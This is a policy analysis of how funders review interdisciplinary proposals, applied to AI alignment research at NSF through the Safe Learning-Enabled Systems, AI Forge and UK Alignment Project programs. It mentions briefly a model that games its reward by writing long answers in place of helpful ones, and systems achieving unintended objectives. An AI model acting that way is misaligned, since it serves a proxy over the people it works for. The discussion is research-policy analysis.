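Davé and colleagues conclude that panel discussion made assessment fairer and more robust. At the first outline stage, assessors scored alone and small groups of chairs settled disagreements. In the later stages, whole panels met, and their agreed scores were more spread out than the averages of the lead assessors' scores. The evaluators take this as a sign that discussion helped separate good proposals from weaker ones.

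Much of the extra spread could arise because averages vary less than the scores that go into them. If three assessors' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of 0.73. A panel that adopted one assessor's score every time would produce a wider spread without judging proposals any better.

The people who ran the panels were less certain than the evaluators. Eight of the 15 chairs and deputy chairs agreed that the full outline meetings were better than the earlier system at identifying strong interdisciplinary proposals. Five of the 13 rovers, college members who watched several panels to check consistency, also agreed. Most of the others were neutral.

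The observers generally saw open discussions in which all three lead assessors gave their views. One team saw little sign that specialists dominated, but an observer from the other team thought that the member who knew most about a topic sometimes swayed the panel. Scientists seemed confident about judging the arts and social science parts of proposals. The observers suspected that this confidence was sometimes misplaced, but had no direct evidence.

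The joint questions have better support. They prevented contradictory demands and let applicants correct misunderstandings before the panel met. One panel member described asking colleagues "naive questions" on the discussion board and getting expert answers, which is a practical way to help reviewers who have expertise in only part of a proposal.

### The missing control group

UKRI cannot tell from the pilot whether the 68 winning projects would have failed elsewhere, because the pilot had no control group. UKRI could have created one by, for example, sending a random half of the proposals to ordinary council panels. Comparing the two rounds does not answer the question either, because UKRI changed the training, guidance, criteria, meetings and limits on applications at about the same time.

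The evaluators relied on opinions instead. Several councils said they would probably not have funded some of the winners, and some said they would have struggled to find suitable reviewers. This is plausible, but the councils had not put the proposals through their own review.

Across the surveys, 90% of responding applicants agreed that the pilot funded interdisciplinary research that the usual schemes would not. But when UKRI asked second-round applicants what they would have done without the pilot, 70% said they would have adapted the proposal for another scheme or funder, and 23% said they would have waited for another opportunity. Some feared that adapting their proposals would weaken the mix of disciplines.

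Even a record of rejections elsewhere would prove little, since most proposals fail in any competition. The pilot included no equally good single-field proposals, so it could not show whether the 68 proposals would have been rejected more often than those.

UKRI could still learn from the nine band A proposals that lost the draw. The college had rated them as highly as the 18 winners, so their success with other funders would be a fair but very small sample of how such projects do elsewhere. A separate study, which the UK government lists among its metascience projects, is following the pilot's cohort and may show how the funded projects turn out. The evaluation was done too early to assess this.

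### Closure of the pilot

UKRI now describes the pilot as complete, with "no future activity". It set up a temporary working group to decide which lessons to build into its other funding, but has not replaced the pilot with a similar scheme. The Innovation and Research Caucus, the research group that created SIFT, reports that the working group has considered the evaluation's recommendations and that UKRI may look at further uses for the score.

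UKRI says it wants more opportunities for multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary research and fewer administrative barriers between councils. It has started to include some of the pilot's methods, such as clearer score definitions, in its general policies. The college's future is less clear. Davé and colleagues urged UKRI to keep it, and 96% of the 253 members who answered a survey were positive about staying on.

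SIFT could help staff notice incoming proposals that need unusual reviewers. Its creators recommend that funders never base a decision on it alone. This is sensible, since applicants would soon learn which sentences score well.

### Canada's standing committee

Canada's three federal research agencies started the Tri-Agency Interdisciplinary Peer Review Committee as a one-year pilot in 2021 and made it permanent in early 2024. The agencies cover the social sciences and humanities (SSHRC), health (CIHR), and the natural sciences and engineering (NSERC). Applicants enter one of the agencies' existing competitions but ask this committee to review their proposal.

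In 2024–25, the committee's fourth year, 55 researchers reviewed 193 applications, according to SSHRC's *Tri-Agency Interdisciplinary Peer Review Committee announces its fourth-year results*. The agencies funded 64 of them.

| Competition | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSHRC Insight Grants | 38 | 15 | 39% |
| SSHRC Insight Development Grants | 41 | 23 | 56% |
| CIHR Project Grants (two rounds) | 77 | 15 | 19% |
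| NSERC Discovery Horizons | 37 | 11 | 30% |
| All | 193 | 64 | 33% |

One committee reviewed all of these proposals, yet the success rate in one competition was almost three times that in another. The agencies' budgets and the number of competitors probably explain more of this difference than the committee's attitude to interdisciplinary work. A fair test would compare each rate with that of the ordinary committees in the same competition and year. It would still have to account for applicants choosing which committee reviews them.

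The Canadian arrangement needs no separate grant scheme, so it avoids one problem of the UK pilot. It also handles far fewer proposals. One winning project, a study of the technical, ethical and regulatory sides of facial recognition, fits the arrangement's purpose well. Others, such as a project on tissue produced by cancer-associated cells, have titles that could belong to proposals sent to an ordinary committee, although it is hard to judge a project's methods from its title.

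### A Dutch panel reassesses four proposals

A funder can also keep its existing panels and give them better questions. Schölvinck and colleagues used earlier research and interviews with nine Dutch grant winners to draw up 12 questions about interdisciplinary proposals. Some concern integration, such as whether the disciplines interact or just work in parallel. Others cover whether the team has the experience and time to work together, and whether the results could change the contributing disciplines.

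The team changed the list in response to the interviews. Grant winners stressed patience and an open attitude, since the same term can mean different things in two fields. They also said it helped to work in a department that valued interdisciplinary research, so the team added a question about this, although it saw a risk that the question could penalise people in traditional departments.

They then invited the 12 members of a 2018 panel to look again at four proposals the panel had funded. Seven took part in a 90-minute online meeting in 2023 and spent about 12 minutes on each proposal. The questions helped them explain what each of them meant by interdisciplinary research, and they preferred the questions to numerical measures based on publications.

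Members of the group found the list too long to score in full and suggested using it to start a discussion. But one member asked how an unscored discussion could decide "who gets funding or not", and the group had no clear answer. Members also doubted that they could judge teamwork from a written application, because applicants would write whatever they thought the panel wanted to hear.

The session tested whether reviewers could use the questions, but not whether the questions changed their decisions. All four proposals had already won, no money depended on the result, and no comparison group discussed them without the questions. A more demanding test would include rejected proposals and give the questions to only half of the reviewers.

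The proposals in that session had come through the Dutch research council's former interdisciplinary office, an earlier experiment in separate review. Applicants chose it instead of one of four disciplinary offices. It used the same criteria as the others, so a proposal earned no credit for being interdisciplinary. Its success rates from 2016 to 2018 averaged 20.4% for mid-career grants and 12.9% for senior ones. Without the other offices' rates for the same years, these figures cannot show whether the office helped.

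### Reviewers who learn from each other

Explicit questions help little if reviewers don't understand the answers. The procedure Laudel studied addressed this by making reviewers learn about each other's fields and giving applicants a stronger role. She argues that it counteracted two sources of strain, the unfamiliar combinations in the proposals and the mixture of disciplines on the panel.

The UK pilot used both ideas nearly two decades later. Its assessors taught each other on the discussion boards and in training, and applicants could answer the joint questions before the panel decided. Laudel thought her procedure suited "moderate" interdisciplinarity, but the pilot went well beyond that, with projects that combined digital art with children's healthcare or old manuscripts with plant science. Its panels managed to agree on such proposals, but nobody knows yet whether they chose well.

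### The case for and against separate panels

Separate panels make the most sense for proposals that fit no existing panel. A panel at the border of two domains has members from both, so it cannot object that a project belongs to the other domain. It also compares unusual proposals with each other, which should reduce any penalty of the kind Seeber suspects.

An obvious objection to the UK pilot is the amount of reviewing it required. With three lead assessors for every outline and full proposal, it needed about 5,100 assessments to make 68 awards, or 75 per award. An ordinary competition with three reviews per proposal and a 20% success rate needs 15 per award. But most of the UK assessments were of short outlines, and the number was high mainly because the pilot funded only about one proposal in 20, which would take a lot of reviewing under any system. The extra work specific to the pilot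 was recruiting, training and matching the assessors. UKRI could have spread this work over many years of competitions if it had kept the college in use.

The isolation of separate schemes is a more serious problem. Once one exists, ordinary panels have an excuse to send interdisciplinary proposals there. Border panels can use the same excuse to send proposals back, and some UK panels did debate whether another scheme should pay. A separate scheme is also easy to close. When the Dutch office and the UK pilot ended, their applicants had to return to disciplinary panels, which had gained little from the experiment unless their members had taken part.

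The third objection is that people will relabel ordinary projects to get money for interdisciplinary research. This evidently happened in the UK, or at least many applicants misunderstood what UKRI wanted. Panels put half of the first round's outlines in the lowest band and told UKRI that many of these were multidisciplinary, applying tools such as AI to another field without real integration. The assessors caught these cases, but they had to read hundreds of them to do so.

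Clearer criteria reduce misunderstandings, but applicants also learn from them what to write. One Dutch panel member feared that people would make proposals "as interdisciplinary as possible", just as researchers had learned to inflate the h-index, a citation score. Checking the reference list might help for a while. Among the 24 Dutch projects, the diversity of a proposal's references had a correlation of 0.75 with the diversity of the papers that followed. But applicants can pad a reference list once they know that it counts.

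On balance, a shared college of trained reviewers looks more useful than a permanent set of separate panels. Ordinary competitions could borrow its members for the proposals that need them, much as Canadian applicants can call on their committee. UKRI's *Review of peer review* suggested in 2023 that funders could use such colleges across all their schemes. COST's results, with matched reviewers and a single pool of proposals, suggest that fair scores don't require a separate competition. Joint questions to applicants would be easy to add almost anywhere, even at a funder such as NSF that has made panel discussion optional.

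Bammer argues, however, that different kinds of interdisciplinary research may need different kinds of review. A project to develop a new technology across two neighbouring fields may need only a well-chosen extra reviewer. The case for a separate panel is stronger when a project joins three distant fields for the first time.

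## What the evidence implies for AI alignment proposals at the National Science Foundation

No funder appears to have published success rates for AI alignment proposals by number of disciplines. NSF has announced safety projects it funded but not those it rejected, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that runs a larger alignment fund, has released only overall totals. We can therefore only infer how alignment proposals fare at NSF from other funders' evidence. That evidence suggests at most a modest disadvantage for proposals that need several fields, and much alignment research doesn't need them.

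### Alignment questions inside and outside machine learning

Much alignment and safety research is ordinary machine learning. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison won NSF money to design algorithms that detect when a system meets data unlike its training data. Machine learning researchers can judge such a project without help. The Australian classification would give it only computing codes, so the interdisciplinary penalty would probably not apply. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, reports that research has focused on reward learning, a technical problem. Research on which values to build in was rarer and mostly conceptual.

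Reward learning also shows where other fields come in. Developers ask people to choose between two answers from a model, A and B, and then fit a reward $r$ to each answer so that

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

If people choose A over B 70% of the time, the fitted reward for A is higher than for B by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Producing that number is a machine learning task. But the number is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 30% of people firmly reject it. How much the objectors should count is a question for economics and political theory. The number also doesn't show whether people chose A because they valued it or because it flattered them, a distinction philosophers have long argued about how to draw.

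*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's reward as an incomplete contract, an idea from economics. A developer can't list every situation in advance, so a model rewarded for helpful answers may learn to write long ones instead. Contracts between people have similar gaps, which norms, economic incentives and the law help to fill. The paper proposes borrowing from welfare economics, contract law, political science and the sociology of norms. It deliberately leaves out the technical details, which is reasonable in a position paper but would probably get a grant proposal rejected.

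The 2026 paper *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* describes governance as "not an external constraint on alignment but its primary medium". On that view, almost every alignment project would need several disciplines. An applicant who relies on it has to convince reviewers of that theory of alignment as well as the merits of the project.

### An agenda that needs several fields

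*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, an agenda that would be hard to reduce to one field. It includes institutions because an AI system that does exactly what its company wants can still harm people if the company has bad goals. In one of the paper's examples, a social media user wants meaningful connection. The platform turns this wish into daily active users, advertisers turn it into ad impressions, and markets turn it into quarterly revenue, by which point little of the original wish is left.

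Edelman and colleagues put part of the blame on how researchers represent values. Preference rankings record what people choose but not why, so compulsive scrolling looks like a considered wish to scroll. Written principles such as "be helpful" leave it unclear whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They propose "thick models of value", which give values more structure, for instance by recording the reasons behind them. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is meant to get past slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what people would attend to in choosing their words, such as kindness or compassion.

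Suppose a team asks NSF to fund a project, based on this agenda, to build AI assistants that bargain for their users in an online marketplace. The proposal is 60% machine learning, 20% philosophy and 20% economics. The philosophers define what separates a value from a passing impulse, and their definition determines the interview questions used to collect the training data. The economists work out whether sellers could exploit assistants that reveal their users' values, and the machine learning researchers change the training objective in response.

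A machine learning reviewer would probably ask for a benchmark showing whether the assistant does better than one trained on ordinary preference data, and ask how many interviews that takes. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and a sceptical reviewer could cite both points.

A philosopher might ask why the team chose this account of values. The interview method defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", and Edelman and colleagues give acquiring wealth as an example of what this excludes. But some people seem to pursue wealth for its own sake. The philosopher might also think the project offers philosophy nothing new, because it applies existing theories.

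The economist could be the hardest reviewer to persuade. The agenda criticises preference rankings, a standard tool of economics, and argues that economists' own fixes, such as disregarding choices made under addiction, depend on value judgements from outside the theory. An economist could fairly ask what the new model predicts that a richer preference model does not. But a reviewer who simply prefers the usual tools might ask the same question, and a program officer would struggle to tell which motive was behind it.

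Conflicts of interest make it harder to find someone who can judge all three parts. *Full-Stack Alignment* has 32 authors, including many of the people who know this combination of fields best. NSF tries to avoid reviewers with conflicts of interest, and recent co-authors of an applicant usually have one. If one of the 32 applied, the other 31 would probably be unavailable as reviewers.

### The Australian estimate applied to this proposal

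Machine learning, philosophy and economics share no branch in the Australian classification. For shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, interdisciplinary distance is

$$\mathrm{IDD} = \frac{1-(0.6^2+0.2^2+0.2^2)}{1-\frac{1}{3}} = \frac{0.56}{0.667} = 0.84.$$

The line that Bromham and colleagues fitted then gives log odds of −1.355 − 0.403 × 0.84 = −1.69, or a success rate of 15.5%. That is about five fewer awards per 100 proposals than the predicted rate of 20.5% for single-field proposals.

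This is an illustration, not a forecast for NSF. The Australian line is an average across all fields, and its cause is unknown. NSF program officers can choose reviewers for a particular proposal, which might narrow or widen the gap. COST's matched reviewers scored interdisciplinary proposals about as highly as others. Success rates also differ between NSF's directorates by far more than the five points in this illustration.

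IDD is also a poor guide to designing a team because of its odd treatment of minor components. Replacing the philosophers with more economists would raise IDD from 0.84 to 0.96 and lower predicted success to 14.9%, even though the project would then span fewer fields.

### Ordinary programs at NSF

The computing directorate is the obvious place for the proposal because most of the work belongs there. After the December 2025 reorganisation, NSF told computing researchers that they would find familiar programs in their "logical location" among the new sections. The project could plausibly go to Computing and AI Foundations if its main result is a new way to train models, but Human-Centered Computing and Education may suit it better if the main result is a way to learn what people value. Reviewers in the second section are more likely to be familiar with interviews as data, though that is a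 guess from its name.

The Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences directorate is another possibility. Its programs have often added closely matched ad hoc reviewers to their panels, but a project that is 60% machine learning invites the objection that computing should pay for it. It might be better for a computing program to lead and ask an economics program to review the proposal or share the cost. Hundreds of awards in FY 2016 drew money from more than one directorate, so program officers can arrange this when they want to.

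NSF has no directorate for philosophy, so the philosophers on this project will nearly always be junior partners in another discipline's program. Whether a philosopher reviews their part depends on the program officer.

NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, partly to understand the "economic and societal implications" of its wide adoption, according to *Super Intelligence*, the agency's main page on AI. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that required agencies to adopt the term, and the page covers AI in general, not only systems that surpass people. The effects of AI on society are a different subject from alignment, but an economist on an alignment team could reasonably ask a program officer whether the project fits.

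### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

NSF has run one program close to alignment. In 2023 it joined two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, to offer $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that learn. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), listed systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, which is a fair description of misalignment. Each grant could be up to $1.5 million over four years.

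The call would have pulled the marketplace project towards computing. Applicants had to define safety in plain English and show, with mathematics or experiments, how far their system achieved it. They also had to test their methods in simulations, prototypes and real systems. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and validation. The philosophers' definition of a value could have supplied the definition of safety. The economists' work on how sellers respond might have fitted under the assumptions about the system's environment, but the 15-page limit would have left little room for it.

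NSF planned to use ad hoc reviewers, panels or both, usually with three to ten outside experts per proposal. The philanthropic partners could observe but had no say in the awards. All four program officers named in the call worked in the computing directorate, although they could have recruited reviewers from any field.

NSF announced 11 awards from the first round, worth $10.9 million. They cover machine learning, robotics, control of physical systems and software verification, with applications such as self-driving cars and power grids. One University of Pennsylvania project combined reinforcement learning, formal methods, learning theory and robotics, so NSF was willing to fund combinations of specialties, at least within computing and engineering. A project by UCLA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign came closest to addressing a question about values. Its stated aim was to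 help align AI with human values and societal norms, but its method was to develop algorithms that check and enforce safety constraints.

None of the 11 summaries describes work in philosophy, economics or governance, though each is only a sentence or two long and could leave out a co-investigator from one of these fields. The bigger uncertainty is whether any philosophers or economists were among the rejected applicants. If none applied, their absence from the list isn't evidence of reviewer bias. Although the list is a good record of what the program funded in its first round, it is weak evidence of how reviewers treated interdisciplinary applicants.

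The second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the program as archived.

### AI Forge

The nearest thing to a successor is AI Forge, which NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, announced in June 2026. It covers interpretability (ways for people to understand AI systems), control (ways to keep their behaviour within limits) and robustness against attack. The old safety program had excluded research on defending systems against attackers. But AI Forge has a narrower purpose, since its 15 research challenges all concern national security.

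AI Forge doesn't use a discipline-based panel. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, universities send five-page abstracts to a nonprofit, Riverside Research, which passes them to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners, who get 12 months of funding, with budgets of up to $1.5 million in the first cycle. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to an earlier request for universities to describe what they could offer.

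Some of these rules suit an interdisciplinary team. A proposal can have any number of co-investigators, including people from other universities, and a pitch lets applicants clear up misunderstandings in person. But each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge in one area, so a team from philosophy, economics and computing must first compete with colleagues at its own university. One year is also very little time for people from three fields to learn to work together.

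The marketplace project would need rewriting as a study of AI control, probably with much less philosophy. In August 2026 the program's website listed no open challenges or active projects. The program expected new calls about every six months, so another could open in early 2027.

### The UK Alignment Project

UK AISI took a different approach with the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with backing from other governments, companies and philanthropic funders. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment. Although the fund openly sought many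 disciplines, only about 7% of applications won funding.

The winners include researchers who would be unusual in NSF's safety program. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, lead a project on the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what an AI system should remember and forget. Another project, on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, has a leader from statistics and electrical engineering, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

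A fund that covers many disciplines doesn't necessarily fund interdisciplinary projects, however. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* calls alignment an interdisciplinary effort but divides it into "discipline-specific questions" and suggests that readers click ahead to the areas that interest them. An economist could therefore answer an economics question without working with a philosopher. The programme is at least multidisciplinary, but its individual projects may not be interdisciplinary. UK AISI has not published how many winning teams combined fields or how such teams fared compared with others.

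This may still be a sensible way to fund the subject. The fund's staff can connect the results, so each project needs reviewers from only one or two fields. It works less well for the marketplace project, where the philosophers' definition has to shape the training data from the beginning.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | NSF and two philanthropic partners | NSF and DARPA | UK AISI and an international coalition |
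| Scope | Safety of systems that learn | Three technical areas for national security | Alignment questions from many disciplines |
| Selection | Outside reviewers advise, program officer recommends | Governing Council, after a pitch | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Grant size | Up to $1.5 million | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Known awards | 11 in the first round | None by August 2026 | 60 |
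| Late 2026 | Archived | Next call possible in early 2027 | Closed |

American researchers were eligible for the UK money, as the awards to Yale, MIT and Stanford show. But the fund is closed. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Would a mixed panel solve the problem?

NSF can avoid discipline-based panels, which is the best argument against worrying about them. A program officer running a dedicated alignment call could put machine learning researchers, economists and philosophers on one panel, much as UKRI did in its pilot.

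The safety program suggests that the wording of a call matters at least as much as who sits on the panel. A philosopher on that panel would still have had to judge proposals by their safety plans and validation. A proposal must also satisfy more specialists on a mixed panel. If each specialist again rejected 30% of proposals independently, adding a specialist from a third field would cut a proposal's chance of passing from 49% to 34%. This is closer to a worst case, because specialists' objections would overlap in a real panel and colleagues might talk a specialist out of an objection.

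In an ordinary program, the outcome depends heavily on the program officer, who since December 2025 has needed only two reviews. If an officer picked reviewers at random in proportion to the marketplace project's fields, two reviewers would both come from machine learning 36% of the time. Four reviewers would all come from machine learning 13% of the time and would cover all three fields 29% of the time. Officers don't pick at random, but the figures show that even four reviews won't reliably cover a proposal like this unless someone chooses the reviewers with care.

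A program officer who likes the project can choose its reviewers carefully, but one with a large backlog may take the first two people who agree to review it. NSF has published nothing that shows which happens more often, so the new rules could help interdisciplinary applicants, hurt them, or mostly make their results depend more on luck.

### Choices for applicants

The best-supported advice is to contact a program officer before choosing where to submit. This advice is based on how NSF works rather than on a measured benefit, but the officer has so much influence over the reviewers and the decision that writing a one-page summary is worth an hour. Applicants should ask which section would lead, whether a program in another directorate might review the proposal or share the cost, and who could judge the parts outside computing. They can also suggest reviewers, ideally ones with publications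 in two of the fields and no conflict of interest.

Applicants whose question needs only machine learning should write a machine learning proposal. Adding a philosopher for show takes up pages and brings in another possible critic. The Australian gap moderately supports this advice, and the UK pilot's assessors quickly spotted proposals that combined disciplines without really integrating them.

If the question does need several fields, the possible penalty is a poor reason to split the project. If two separate proposals each had the 20.5% success rate of a single-field Australian proposal, and the decisions were independent, both would be funded only about 4% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the combined project. Splitting makes sense only when each part would be worth doing alone, as with many of the questions on the UK list.

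Moderate evidence supports spending pages on method rather than on the benefits of combining fields. In the UK pilot, panels doubted the approach in nearly all the well-integrated outlines they rejected. For the marketplace project, this means including a test that could show the philosophers' definition to be useless, such as a comparison with an assistant trained on ordinary preference data. Citing the literature of all three fields is also worthwhile. The evidence for this comes from journal manuscripts rather than proposals, but adding the citations takes almost no effort.

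### Choices for NSF

NSF's most useful step would be to have its Office of Metascience classify all proposals by their text and compare the success rates of each type within the same program. The case for doing this is strong whether or not a penalty exists, because the results would show whether NSF has a problem to fix.

The evidence for changing how NSF reviews these proposals is weaker. Program officers could make sure each major part of a proposal has a reviewer and could borrow the UK pilot's joint questions to applicants, although nobody has shown that such questions change which projects win. If NSF offers another alignment program, it could also accept evidence other than a tested system, such as a proof about incentives, so that economists and philosophers can apply without presenting their work as engineering. This last suggestion is a judgement about scope, and the list of past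 awards can't show whether it would bring in better research.

NSF could learn more from a trial than from another survey by randomly assigning interdisciplinary proposals to either ordinary review or review with an expert from each field involved. The trial would need about 920 proposals in each group, or 1,840 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 15.5% and 20.5%. Alignment proposals alone would not be enough, since the Alignment Project received fewer than half that many even with applicants from around the world. NSF would have to include interdisciplinary proposals from many fields, or run a smaller trial in which both sets of reviewers score the same proposals.
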